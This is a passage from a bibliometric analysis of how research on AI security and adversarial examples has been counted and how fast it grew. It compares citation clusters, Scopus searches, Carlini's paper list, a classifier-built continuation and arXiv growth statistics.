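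On the other hand, the three clusters leave out some work that belongs to the field. They don't include the clusters Toney and Probasco found on deceiving face and iris recognition, although someone who holds a photograph up to a camera to pass as another person is attacking a recognition system. Researchers in that area usually write about "presentation attacks" or "spoofing", and neither term was among the keywords. Research on stealing models or extracting their training data may also be in clusters about privacy. The total is therefore a rough estimate for one large part of the field.

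### When the clusters grew

Toner and Acharya found almost no papers in the robustness clusters before 2014. The number rose slowly from about 2015 and sharply from about 2017. Adversa's count rose in much the same way. CSET's collection includes arXiv, so the two counts share many papers. But CSET and Adversa selected papers in different ways, so the timing is unlikely to be a product of either method.

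The near absence of papers before 2014 is a less reliable finding, because citation links depend on what authors considered related. A 2005 paper on evading a spam filter would mostly cite other work on spam, and later papers on spam would cite it, so it could easily end up in a cluster on spam filtering. Toner and Acharya would then have missed it, because they chose clusters by subject and shortlisted them using only titles from the last five years. Their chart mainly shows the growth of the literature on deep networks and is weak evidence about whether the field began in 2014.

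Toner and Acharya date Szegedy and colleagues' paper to 2014 and Goodfellow and colleagues' to 2015, in each case the year after it first appeared on arXiv. If the other papers in the chart are dated the same way, the growth began somewhat earlier than the chart shows.

### How citation clusters fail

A paper enters a cluster only if it cites, or is cited by, at least one other paper in the collection. Nearly all research papers cite something, so this rule would exclude few of them if databases recorded references completely. But the records are incomplete, and a paper with no recorded references is excluded unless another paper cites it. Obscure papers and those from publications that the databases cover badly are most likely to be excluded.

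The map also leaves out small clusters. At the time of Toney and Probasco's study, it showed only those with at least 50 papers, five of them from the previous five years. Adversa counted 19 papers for 2010 to 2014 together, so a map drawn at the end of 2014 might have had no cluster for attacks on machine learning. The early papers are visible today because later authors cited them, so clusters are a poor way to spot a field that has just started.

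Papers on mixed subjects are always hard to group by citation links. A study of attacks on speech recognition has links to research on attacks and to research on speech, and it may be grouped with the speech research. Toner and Acharya expected this in their own data and wrote that plenty of relevant papers were probably scattered across clusters they had not selected.

The main difficulty in repeating a count is that the clusters change. Each new paper adds citations, and from time to time CSET recalculates the whole map. It did so in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their clusters, so the clusters in their tables no longer existed when the study came out. For each one, they gave the number of the most similar new cluster. Their largest cluster, number 3735, was most similar to new cluster 2381, in which Toney and Probasco later measured the change in vocabulary. The two studies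 therefore describe similar but not identical groups of papers.

The December 2023 version of CSET's map had over 85,000 clusters, well below the earlier 120,000 (CSET, 2023). A later redesign began grouping articles by the wording of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. According to *Big changes to the Map of Science*, a post from the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that maintains the map, grouping by citations alone had sometimes joined articles on "wildly different themes" because one happened to cite another. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Map of Science* had over 91,000 clusters at its update of 15 October 2026.

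The new method should produce fewer odd groupings, which would raise precision. But citations were useful for measuring growth partly because they do not depend on an author's choice of words, and the new method loses some of that independence. A paper like Szegedy and colleagues', whose abstract lacks the field's later vocabulary, is now less likely to be grouped with the papers it inspired. How often this happens is unknown.

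### Counts from Scopus

In *A survey on adversarial attacks in computer vision*, Long, Gao and colleagues (2022) analysed 5,923 articles from Scopus, a large commercial database of journal articles and conference papers. They used the program VOSviewer to map how the articles cite one another, and looked for trends in the keywords.

Citations have a different role here than in the CSET studies. Long and colleagues first collected their articles from Scopus and then used citations to arrange them. The map could show that an article was isolated from the rest, but it could not add relevant papers that the search had missed. The recall of their set therefore depends on how they searched.

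Long and colleagues' abstract gives the total without search terms or a range of years. The article's keywords are "deep learning", "adversarial attack", "black-box attack", "white-box attack" and "robustness". (In a white-box attack the attacker can inspect the model, and in a black-box attack they can only observe how it responds.) These keywords suggest a focus on evasion, but the team may have searched for different words. They put the data behind their map online, so others can check which articles they included, but Adversa's report offers no comparable check.

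The figure of 5,923 is close to the 5,640 from Toner and Acharya's clusters, but this is probably a coincidence. Long and colleagues published in October 2022, more than a year after CSET had redrawn the map used for the other figure. The literature was growing fast, so their later closing date raised their total, while using one database instead of six collections lowered it.

Paracha and Arshad (2024), in *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning*, analysed Scopus publications on the security of machine learning from 2000 to 2023, a longer period that includes the early work on spam filters and intrusion detection. Their abstract, like that of Long and colleagues, does not include the search terms.

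Their main statement about growth is hard to use. They report 40 percent more publications in 2021–2022 "compared to 2020–2022", but the longer period contains the shorter one, so it cannot have the smaller total. Comparing yearly averages does not help either, because it would mean that 2021 and 2022 together had 14 times as many publications as 2020. The second period is most likely a misprint, perhaps for 2020–2021, but that is a guess.

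Paracha and Arshad also report that more than 90 percent of the publications were in journals. This share is surprisingly high, because many of the field's best-known papers, including those of Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues, appeared on arXiv and at a machine learning conference. Either the search favoured journals or the figure refers only to part of the data. A set dominated by journals would miss much of the field's most influential work and would tend to date the growth too late, since journal articles often come out many months after the preprint.

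## Hand-kept lists and trained classifiers

A specialist who reads titles and abstracts can avoid many of the errors of keyword searches and citation maps. Such a reader knows when "adversarial" refers to a generative network, and recognises an attack on speech recognition even if the paper mostly cites speech research. However, this takes a lot of work. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, published the best-known hand-kept list in 2019 and maintained it until September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries.

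### Carlini's list of adversarial example papers

Carlini's only requirement for including a paper was that it be mainly about adversarial examples or use them extensively. He called the list "unfiltered" because he did not select papers for quality. He warned that there were too many papers for him to guarantee he had found them all.

This rule includes papers that use adversarial examples only to explain how a model works, which Adversa left out. But read strictly, it excludes research on data poisoning and model theft, which Adversa counted.

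In late November 2019, Carlini put his list at more than 1,000 papers. Adversa's running total would have been around 1,800 by then, assuming that papers came out evenly over the year. Work on poisoning and extraction may explain much of the gap. But "more than 1,000" is a lower limit, so the share of the field that dealt with adversarial examples cannot be calculated from these two figures.

From then until September 2025, the list grew by an average of about 2,200 papers a year. This average is calculated from only two totals, so it does not show in which years the list grew fastest.

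Nobody could read every new arXiv paper to keep such a list up to date, so a program had to make the first selection. Peter Lorenz keeps a parallel list that is modelled on Carlini's and uses the same rule. An earlier version of his page, *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)* (2024), described a program that automatically added new papers and gave each one a probability of being about adversarial examples. About twice a week, Lorenz went through the new entries and removed those that did not belong. Carlini worked in much the same way.

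Under this arrangement, the list's precision depends mainly on the person and its recall mainly on the program. Someone who checks the new entries can delete an irrelevant paper, such as one on generative networks, but will never see a relevant paper that the program scored too low to add. The latest entries are less reliable until someone checks them.

Like Adversa's count, both lists cover only arXiv, although Lorenz may later add papers from a preprint archive for cryptography.

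### How the Waseda continuation selects papers

A research group at Waseda University in Tokyo continued the list where Carlini stopped. According to Waseda's *New pages*, a program collects papers from arXiv every week and selects them with a classifier trained on Carlini's 13,697 entries. The group invites readers to report missing papers but mentions no regular check by hand. On 1 September 2026 the continuation listed 2,806 papers, all submitted to arXiv since 15 September 2025.

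The program first turns the text of each paper into numbers with a method called TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". A word gets a high number if it occurs often in the paper but in few other papers. In the basic version,

weight of a word = occurrences in the paper × log(all papers ÷ papers containing the word).

Suppose "model" occurs in 5,000 of a collection's 10,000 papers and "perturbation" in 100. With natural logarithms, one occurrence of "model" has a weight of log 2, or about 0.7, and one occurrence of "perturbation" has a weight of log 100, or about 4.6. The rarer word counts almost seven times as much because it is a better indicator of the paper's subject. Word order has no effect.

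The next step is logistic regression, which combines these weights into a score. Each word also has a coefficient, positive if the word suggests that a paper belongs and negative if it suggests the opposite. The program multiplies each weight by its coefficient and adds up the results, together with a constant, to get a total z. It then converts z into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

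A total of 0 gives a score of 50 percent, and a total of 1 gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the coefficients so that papers on Carlini's list get high scores and other papers get low ones.

Waseda University's list includes every paper that scores at least 40 percent. The program sorts papers by the month in their arXiv identifier. arXiv assigns the identifier when a paper first arrives, so later revisions do not change its month. The list has 295 papers for June 2026, 220 for July and 226 for August.

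Anyone with the same training data and settings could repeat this procedure, which is an advantage over Carlini's personal judgement. But the program copies that judgement only as far as word counts can capture it.

### Why a high AUC does not guarantee a clean list

The Waseda University group reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.998 on held-out data, meaning labelled papers that it kept out of the training. The curve plots the share of relevant papers that score above a cut-off against the share of irrelevant papers that do, for every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant paper scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

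An AUC of 0.998 means that the irrelevant paper scores higher in only 2 of every 1,000 such pairs. That is an excellent result, but irrelevant papers are far more common than relevant ones. *Monthly Submissions*, arXiv's own tally, listed a total of 2,980,812 papers as of March 2026. Even if all of Carlini's entries belong on his list, they make up fewer than one in 200 of those papers.

The number of errors on the list depends on the false positive rate, the share of irrelevant papers that score above the cut-off. Waseda does not report this rate, so the example below assumes one, but the monthly volume is real. Boboris (2026) reported on arXiv's blog, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, that the repository received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Suppose that 160 of them were about adversarial examples and that the classifier found 150 of these. It could also have wrongly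 accepted any of the 40,203 irrelevant papers.

| Assumed false positive rate | Irrelevant papers listed | All papers listed | Irrelevant share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 20 | 170 | 12% |
| 0.2% | 80 | 230 | 35% |
| 1% | 402 | 552 | 73% |

A classifier that correctly rejects 99 percent of irrelevant papers would thus produce a list that is mostly wrong. Waseda's classifier must do better than that if it screens all of arXiv. arXiv receives about 40,000 papers a month, so the classifier's false positive rate would be at most 0.6 percent even if all 226 of its entries for August were wrong. But even at a rate of 0.2 percent, about a third of the entries in a list as long as Waseda's would be irrelevant.

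The AUC cannot be used to determine which rate is right, because it averages over all cut-offs. One classifier might rank 90 percent of the relevant papers above every irrelevant one, and each of the rest below 2 percent of the irrelevant papers. Another might rank every relevant paper below the same 0.2 percent of irrelevant papers. Both have an AUC of 0.998, but only the first could produce a clean list that includes most of the relevant papers.

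The result also depends on which irrelevant papers Waseda used in the test, and its short description of the method does not specify them. If they were a random sample from arXiv, many would have been about subjects such as astronomy or algebra, which are easy to reject. Papers on computer security are much harder to reject, and a test with few of them would give a high AUC while revealing little about the likely errors.

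For the same reason, screening only computer science papers would barely reduce the number of errors. *Authors and titles for August 2025* lists 11,923 entries in arXiv's computer science section, far fewer than arXiv now receives in a month across all subjects. But the classifier would have rejected most of the excluded papers anyway, and the false positive rate among the remaining papers would be higher.

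False positives can also make a list grow when the research it tracks does not. According to Boboris, arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024, about half the number it received two years later. If the classifier had found 150 relevant papers in each of those months and wrongly accepted 0.2 percent of the rest, the list would have grown from 191 papers to 230, or by 20 percent. On 1 October 2026, arXiv tightened its limits on how much each person can submit, but Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions for that month.

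The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many entries are wrong. A classifier is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the papers with a score of 70 percent belong on the list, and likewise for other scores. The 226 August entries have an average score of about 67 percent. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 150 of them meet Carlini's rule and about 75 do not.

That condition may not hold. If, for example, half of the training examples were relevant papers, a far higher share than on arXiv, the program's scores would tend to be too high. Still, the share of entries about AI security as a whole is probably higher than the share that meet Carlini's rule, because many of the low-scoring entries are about poisoning, backdoors and other attacks on AI systems.

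### Mistakes and new subjects on the list

Some of the wrong entries are easy to spot from their titles. An August paper on using machine learning to detect SQL injection scored 73 percent. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website's input field, for example to read other users' records. The learning system protects the website, and nothing in the title suggests that anyone attacks the system itself.

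Waseda University's list also has a June paper on defences against Rowhammer, a way of corrupting computer memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. The paper uses "model checkers", programs that test whether a design meets its specification and need not involve machine learning. It scored 69 percent. An August paper on using Rowhammer to insert a backdoor into a deployed model scored only 52 percent. A person counting AI security papers would include only the August paper.

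Among the other entries, a paper on logic locking, a technique for protecting chip designs, scored 55 percent, and one on training generative adversarial networks scored 40 percent. A study of neural networks' robustness to random noise scored 90 percent, although random noise involves no attacker.

A higher cut-off would therefore not solve the problem. At 70 percent, the list would keep the papers on SQL injection and random noise but lose more than half of the August entries. The lost entries would include a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads, such as a web page. That benchmark plainly concerns AI security but scored 41 percent.

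It is less clearly about adversarial examples, and the same is true of the many entries on jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. At least 12 of the August titles contain the word "jailbreak", and at least 11 others mention prompt injection. Hardly anyone was researching jailbreaks when Carlini published his list in 2019. An adversarial example then was usually a picture with changes too small to notice, whereas a jailbreak can be a whole paragraph written from scratch.

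Inputs that fool image classifiers and inputs that attack language models can both reasonably be called adversarial examples, since both are designed to make a model misbehave. Carlini's rule could therefore stay the same for six years while the research it covered changed. Part of the growth to 13,697 papers presumably came from work on attacking language models. Anyone measuring the growth of research on fooling image classifiers would have to exclude those papers.

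The continuation can also miss papers on new subjects. Four August papers deal with "skills", packages of instructions that an AI agent can load for a particular task. They score between 42 and 53 percent, just above the cut-off. The term became common in this sense only after Carlini's list had ended, so the classifier had few examples to learn from. Similar papers that scored 39 percent would be left out. Unless Waseda retrains the classifier on newer papers, its recall will probably fall as the vocabulary changes, and the list will understate growth in the newest areas.

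The continuation's 2,806 papers correspond to about 2,900 a year, compared with Carlini's average of about 2,200. Some increase is likely, but the figures are hard to compare because a program selected the continuation's papers unchecked, while a person had reviewed Carlini's list. The continuation also covers a single recent year, and Carlini's average includes 2020, when far fewer papers appeared.

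### Estimating what two lists both missed

Two lists of the same literature can be used to estimate how many papers are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch have marks. Let n1 and n2 be the lengths of the two lists, m the number of papers on both, and N the unknown total.

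If the second list is like a random sample of the literature, the share of it that also appears on the first list should be about the same as the first list's share of the whole literature:

m ÷ n2 = n1 ÷ N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 ÷ m.

For example, suppose that list A has 800 papers, list B has 600, and 480 papers are on both. (All the numbers in this example and its variations are invented.) The estimate is

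N = 800 × 600 ÷ 480 = 1,000.

Together the lists contain 800 + 600 − 480 = 920 different papers, so about 80 are missing from both. The method also estimates each list's recall without a complete bibliography. List A has 480 of the 600 papers on list B, which suggests a recall of 80 percent.

The calculation requires that a paper's presence on one list does not make it more or less likely to be on the other. The clearest violation is copying. Suppose that there really are 1,000 papers, and that the compiler of list B copied all 800 papers from list A and then found 100 more. List B now has 900 papers, 800 of which are on both lists, and the formula gives

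N = 800 × 900 ÷ 800 = 900.

By this estimate, list B is complete, although it is missing 100 papers. The formula would give the same result if 10,000 were missing, because it always returns the length of list B when list B contains all of list A.

SourcePulse's *Adversarial_Examples_Papers by Trustworthy-AI-Group* describes a list that incorporated Carlini's data up to 1 September 2023. Comparing that list with Carlini's for the years before that date would mostly measure how much its compilers had copied.

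Waseda's continuation is unsuitable for another reason. It starts where Carlini's list stops, so they have essentially no overlap. Even if Waseda ran its classifier on earlier years, the comparison would be unreliable, because the classifier was trained on Carlini's list.

Lorenz's and Carlini's lists do overlap in time, and a comparison would be more informative if Lorenz compiled his entries separately. But both men relied on programs that score papers by their words, so both could easily miss the same unusually worded papers. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 papers use wording that neither program recognises. Of the other 800, list A has 640, list B has 480, and 384 are on both. The estimate is then

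N = 640 × 480 ÷ 384 = 800,

which leaves out exactly the 200 papers that neither program could find.

The estimate can also be too large. A paper on data poisoning might be on Adversa's list but not on Carlini's because his rule excludes it. Counting that absence as an oversight would make m too small, which raises the estimate. Before comparing two lists, one would have to restrict both to the same subject and period and remove the papers that do not belong.

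Carlini's list and CSET's cluster on adversarial examples would make a better pair, because CSET's original clusters grouped papers by citations and Carlini's program selected them by words. Each could therefore include papers that the other missed. The two methods would not be fully independent, since both could easily miss an obscure paper with unusual wording, and the estimate would probably still be too low as a result.

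## How fast the literature grew compared with machine learning as a whole

Adversa's yearly figures imply that the literature grew 3.9-fold in 2017, 2.8-fold in 2018 and 1.6-fold in 2019. Although relative growth slowed, the year-on-year increase in papers posted rose from 162 in 2017 to 399 in 2018, then dipped to 385 in 2019.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The doubling time makes it possible to compare growth over periods of different lengths. It is the time a quantity would take to double if it grew at a constant rate:

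doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln(last count ÷ first count),

where ln is the natural logarithm. From 2015 to 2019, the yearly output rose from 20 papers to 1,002, which gives

48 months × 0.693 ÷ ln(1,002 ÷ 20) = 8.5 months.

From 2018 to 2019 alone, the doubling time was about 17 months.

| Year | Papers | Increase on the previous year | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
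| 2015 | 20 | 15 | 4.0 | 6 months |
| 2016 | 56 | 36 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| 2017 | 218 | 162 | 3.9 | 6 months |
| 2018 | 617 | 399 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| 2019 | 1,002 | 385 | 1.6 | 17 months |
| 2020 (provisional) | over 1,500 | over 498 | over 1.5 | under 21 months |

The average of 8.5 months fits the end of the decade poorly. Projecting from it in early 2020 would have given about 2,670 papers for that year, but Adversa's provisional figure is a little over 1,500.

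The slowdown in 2019 is too large to be a counting error. If growth had stayed at 2.8-fold, researchers would have posted about 1,750 papers that year, and Adversa would have missed more than 700 of them. It could have missed some, particularly if it collected part of its data before the newest papers were easy to find, but hardly that many.

Growth rates mean very little for 2010 to 2014, when the yearly count was between two and five. Output rose 2.5-fold from 2012 to 2013, almost as fast as in 2018, but that was an increase of only three papers. If one of the 2013 papers had reached arXiv a few weeks earlier and been counted in 2012, the growth factor would have been 1.3 and the doubling time 29 months instead of nine.

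Chance alone produces changes of this size. If papers appear independently at a steady average rate, a yearly count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. A count that averages four papers a year would therefore vary by about two, or 50 percent, and one that averages 1,000 would vary by about 32, or 3 percent. The five early counts vary no more than expected from chance, so they are consistent with no growth.

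The choice of starting year matters for the same reason. The doubling time up to 2019 is almost 14 months when measured from 2010, which had four papers, but just over nine months when measured from 2012, which had two. The 2015 count of 20 papers is also small, but the result depends less on it. The doubling time from 2015 to 2019 would have been 7.9 months if the 2015 count had been 15, and 9.0 months if it had been 25.

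### How the counts compare

Two counts of AI safety research, a wider subject, give context for the AI security counts. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published up to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90 percent of the results they sampled were relevant. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a model to recognise relevant articles in CSET's collection. According to *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO's definition of AI safety is very broad and includes security, and the model sometimes accepts irrelevant articles.

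The table below sets ETO's total beside the main counts of AI security research.

| Source | Scope | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | AI security papers on arXiv | Two years up to December 2017 | over 150 |
| Adversa | Attacks and defences, arXiv only | 2010–2019 | 1,932 |
| Dickson (TechTalks) | arXiv abstracts with "adversarial attacks" or "adversarial examples" | 2020, up to mid-December | about 1,100 |
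| Toner and Acharya | Three robustness clusters from six collections | Up to about 2021 | about 5,640 |
| Long and colleagues | Attacks in computer vision, Scopus | Up to 2022 | 5,923 |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | arXiv references on the field, search terms not stated | 2021 to July 2024 | over 11,354 |
| Carlini | Adversarial examples, arXiv only | Up to September 2025 | 13,697 |
| Waseda University | Continuation of Carlini's list by a program | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2,806 |
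| ETO | AI safety in a very broad sense | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 |

Only some of these sources show when the rise began. Adversa's count and Toner and Acharya's clusters both began to grow in about 2015 and grew steeply from about 2017. Juric and colleagues also found a significant increase in AI safety research since 2015, with strong growth in adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks). Two of their three databases consist mainly of published work, so the rise was not confined to arXiv. But they warn that a growing number of journals and conferences may have contributed to the increase.

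The totals differ largely because the literature grows quickly and the counts end at different times. Adversa's running total grew by at least 78 percent in 2020 alone. Carlini's list covers a narrower subject but is about seven times as long as Adversa's, mainly because he kept adding papers for almost six more years.

Scope and choice of database explain much of the remaining difference between the counts. Toner and Acharya's estimate is well above Adversa's running total for 2020, but they used six collections instead of one and included research on accidental failures. NIST's figure works out to almost 3,200 papers a year, while Carlini's list, which covers a narrower subject, averages about 2,200.

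### Machine learning over the same years

Machine learning as a whole also grew quickly, so some of the increase would have happened even if researchers had not become more interested in attacks. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, found that the number of AI papers posted on arXiv each month doubled roughly every 23 months. They counted papers in four categories: artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, and the machine learning categories under computer science and statistics.

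The AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University, covers seven categories, including computer vision, language and robotics. It reports 5,478 papers for 2015 and 34,736 for 2020, a 6.3-fold increase. This is equivalent to doubling every 22.5 months, very close to Krenn and colleagues' figure.

| Literature | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security papers on arXiv (Adversa) | 2015–2020 | over 75-fold | under 10 months |
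| AI papers on arXiv, seven categories (AI Index) | 2015–2020 | 6.3-fold | 22.5 months |
| Deep learning papers on arXiv (AI Index) | Five years to 2019 | almost sixfold | about 23 months |
| Peer-reviewed AI publications in Scopus (AI Index) | 2000–2019 | nearly 12-fold | about 64 months |

AI security research grew much faster than deep learning, the target of most of the new attacks. Deep learning papers increased almost sixfold in five years, while AI security papers went from 5 in 2014 to 1,002 in 2019, so the growth of deep learning does not by itself explain the increase. The fastest-growing categories in the AI Index, robotics and machine learning, grew only about 11-fold and tenfold between 2015 and 2020.

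If AI security output had doubled every 23 months from 2015, as machine learning output did overall, researchers would have posted about 85 papers in 2019. They posted almost 12 times as many. The general growth of machine learning therefore accounts for a factor of about 4.2 in the 50-fold increase over those four years, and the growing share of papers on attacks and defences accounts for the remaining factor of about 12.

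Research on AI security and machine learning as a whole took off at about the same time. *From inference to prediction* (2026), an analysis of the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, describes steady growth in machine learning papers from 1990 until about 2015 and exponential growth afterwards. *(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms* (2020) tracks the terms "machine learning", "neural networks" and "deep learning" in arXiv titles and abstracts from 2005 to 2018. The share of articles with these terms rose sharply from 2014. The growth of arXiv itself cannot explain a rising share, but authors' greater readiness to use fashionable terms might explain some of it.

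Szegedy and colleagues' discovery coincided with the spread of deep learning, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the first rise in AI security research. Both were probably necessary. The discovery gave researchers a problem to work on, which mattered more as deep learning spread and many more people became able to study it.

### The share of machine learning papers that concern security

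arXiv's machine learning category under computer science had only 334 entries in 2010, according to *Authors and titles for 2010*. Adversa's four papers for that year are equal to 1.2 percent of that number, and one paper more or less would change the share by 0.3 percentage points. The machine learning category under statistics had another 253 entries, according to its own *Authors and titles for 2010*, though many papers may appear in both. With the two categories combined, the share would be between 0.7 and 1.2 percent, depending on the overlap.

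For 2019, the size of arXiv's computer science category for machine learning (cs.LG) has to be estimated from monthly listings. *Authors and titles for cs.LG in Jan 2019* has 1,097 entries. The equivalent listings have 1,218 for February, 1,076 for March, 1,864 for June, 1,593 for July, 1,758 for September and 2,237 for October. The seven months total 10,843 papers. If the other five had the same average, the total for the year would be about 18,600.

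Monthly numbers vary too much for that to be entirely safe, but arXiv's totals for computer science offer a way to adjust for busy and quiet months. *Article statistics for 2019* gives 56,006 entries for the year, including papers that authors also filed under other subjects. The seven months account for 31,941 of these, or 57 percent. If they also account for 57 percent of the machine learning papers, the year's total is

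10,843 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 19,000.

The two estimates differ by only 2 percent, so Adversa's 1,002 papers for 2019 equal about 5.3 percent of the category, more than four times the 2010 percentage.

This comparison leaves out a fall in AI security's share of machine learning papers in the first half of the decade. AI security research stayed at two to five papers a year until 2014, while machine learning kept growing. At Krenn and colleagues' growth rate, the number of machine learning papers would have more than quadrupled between 2010 and 2014. AI security's share would then have fallen from about 1.2 percent to about 0.35 percent before it began to rise.

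The AI Index figures show the later rise more clearly. The 20 papers from 2015 equal 0.37 percent of the papers in the index's seven categories, and the 1,500 papers from 2020 equal 4.3 percent. The share grew about 12-fold in five years.

These percentages are approximate because the totals leave out categories that contain some AI security papers. A paper on evading malware detectors, for example, might appear only under cryptography and security. The totals also depend on the method of counting papers that belong to several categories. In the AI Index, machine learning under computer science makes up 32 percent of the 2020 total, or about 11,100 papers, far fewer than the 19,000 estimated from the listings for 2019. The gap most likely arises because the listings include papers whose main category is something else, while the AI Index counts each paper once.

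The choice of comparison can even reverse which of two subjects looks larger. ETO puts AI safety at only about 2 percent of AI research, although its definition of safety is much broader than AI security. Its collection contains many journal articles, including applications of AI in other sciences, and few of them deal with attacks or safety. arXiv has a larger proportion of papers about AI methods themselves.

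AI security's share was still rising in 2020, but much more slowly. AI security output grew by at least 50 percent that year, compared with 183 percent in 2018. Robotics, the fastest-growing of the seven categories in the AI Index, had 35.8 percent more papers in 2020 than in 2019, so the seven together cannot have grown faster than that.

### Correcting for the spread of arXiv

A count based on arXiv can grow because researchers write more papers or because they post a larger share of them:

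papers on arXiv = papers written × share posted.

Growth factors multiply in the same way. With growth rates on a logarithmic scale, as in the doubling time formula, the relation becomes a sum:

observed growth rate = true growth rate + growth rate of the share posted.

According to the AI Index, the number of AI journal articles rose by 19.6 percent from 2018 to 2019, a rate that would double the number in almost four years. AI papers on arXiv doubled in about half that time. Longer delays at journals and the importance of conferences in computer science may explain some of the difference, but part of it probably comes from the growing habit of posting papers on arXiv.

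Sutton and Gong (2017) measured how often researchers post their papers on arXiv by searching it for all 82,427 papers that 63 selective computer science conferences published from 2007 to 2017. They counted a match only when the title was identical and at least one author name was shared. All 25 matches they checked by hand were correct, and they estimated that the method found 94 percent of the papers that were on arXiv.

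In 2007, about 1 percent of the conference papers were on arXiv. By 2017 the share was 23 percent. On the logarithmic scale, this is a growth rate of

ln(23 ÷ 1) ÷ 10 years = 0.31 a year.

The number of AI security papers on arXiv grew at a continuous rate of 0.98 a year from 2015 to 2019, which means it doubled every 8.5 months and grew about 50-fold over the four years. If AI security researchers took up arXiv at the same pace as computer scientists in general, that adoption accounts for 0.31 of the rate, and the number of papers written grew at 0.67 a year. It would then have doubled in a little over 12 months and grown about 14-fold over the four years.

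This correction is rough because it relies on an average across fields that range from theoretical computer science, where most authors used arXiv, to some where almost nobody did. Sutton and Gong found that use had risen sharply since 2014 in computer vision and language processing, where much of the new research on adversarial examples appeared. The correction for 2015 to 2017 may therefore be too small for those two fields.

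For machine learning in the narrower sense, it is probably too large towards the end of the decade, because authors had less room to increase their use of arXiv. In 2017, 278 of the 427 papers at the machine learning conference ICML were already there, or 65 percent. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, put the figure for that year's NIPS conference above 50 percent. Even if every ICML author had used arXiv by 2019, the change would have multiplied the number of papers from that conference by only

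100 ÷ 65 = 1.54.

The yearly count of AI security papers grew 4.6-fold between 2017 and 2019. If ICML was typical, output must have at least tripled, even after allowing for a larger share of papers being posted to arXiv. The same calculation using AAAI, a more general AI conference, gives a much lower minimum because only 25 percent of its papers were on arXiv in 2017.

*How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) points out that Sutton and Gong's method leaves out arXiv papers that appear in journals or at other conferences. The method also leaves out papers that were never accepted anywhere, which Adversa counts. More unaccepted papers would raise the number on arXiv without changing the share that Sutton and Gong measured.

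When authors post their papers can also affect measured growth. Of the 2017 conference papers that Sutton and Gong found on arXiv, 56 percent had been posted before the conference announced its decisions. If more authors start posting when they submit a paper instead of waiting for acceptance, some papers move into an earlier calendar year, which inflates measured growth while the habit is changing.

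The growing use of arXiv affects the comparison with machine learning less than it affects the measured growth rate of AI security research. If AI security researchers and other machine learning researchers adopted arXiv equally fast, dividing one count by the other cancels the effect. Even the corrected doubling time for AI security, about 12 months, is much shorter than the uncorrected 22.5 months for AI papers on arXiv.

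The effect does not cancel out completely, because the people who did the research changed. Many early papers came from computer security, and later ones more often came from machine learning. Sutton and Gong's study included three leading security conferences, but none was among the 17 conferences with at least ten papers on arXiv in 2017. (Data for that year were not yet available for about a third of the 63 conferences, so this is not conclusive.) If AI security researchers were only half as likely as other machine learning researchers to use arXiv in 2010, the true share that year was about 2.4 percent instead of 1.2. The overall rise to 5.3 percent would then have been roughly twofold instead of more than fourfold.

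### Growth after 2020

Adversa predicted in 2021 that the total amount of research would double "in coming years". This forecast was cautious, because even at a constant 1,500 new papers a year, the total would have doubled in less than two and a half years.

No yearly series continues Adversa's count, but two totals in the table give a rough idea of later growth. Dickson's search implies about 1,150 papers on adversarial examples and attacks in all of 2020. Carlini's list grew by at most about 12,700 papers between late November 2019 and September 2025. If output had kept doubling every 17 months from 1,150 papers in 2020, the list would have grown by about 28,000.

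The actual increase is equivalent to constant growth of about 28 percent a year, or a doubling time of nearly three years. Dickson's two phrases probably missed papers that Carlini included, so the starting figure may be too low and the growth rate too high. If the starting figure were 1,500 papers, the rate would be about 17 percent a year. At either rate, research on adversarial examples seems to have grown much more slowly than in the 2010s, and more slowly than the 44 percent a year implied by Krenn and colleagues' doubling time for AI papers. The slowdown is probably greater for research on attacks on image classifiers, since part of the list's later growth came from research on language models.

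An average rate cannot show whether output rose steadily, levelled off or fell for a time before rising again. Reviews of narrow topics contain too few papers to help much. For example, in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed attacks on models that use tables of data, such as bank transactions or patients' laboratory results. They found 53 studies, after excluding those mainly about defences. Spread over several years, 53 studies would give yearly counts not much larger than Adversa's for the early 2010s, so a flat stretch could easily be due to chance.

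Broader research on AI safety grew faster. ETO reports that yearly output rose 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, with an especially large jump in 2023. That increase implies a doubling time of about 29 months. Most of that period falls after the boom in research on adversarial examples had begun to slow, but ETO's definition covers so much else that its figures cannot show how fast AI security research grew.

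Counts of AI safety papers can differ widely from counts of AI security papers. A 2026 count of every paper accepted at the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) from 2019 onwards classed only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as AI safety. Adversa found 1,002 papers on attacks and defences for the same year. AI security papers equalled 5.3 percent of the number in arXiv's machine learning category, and the same percentage of the conference papers would be about 140.

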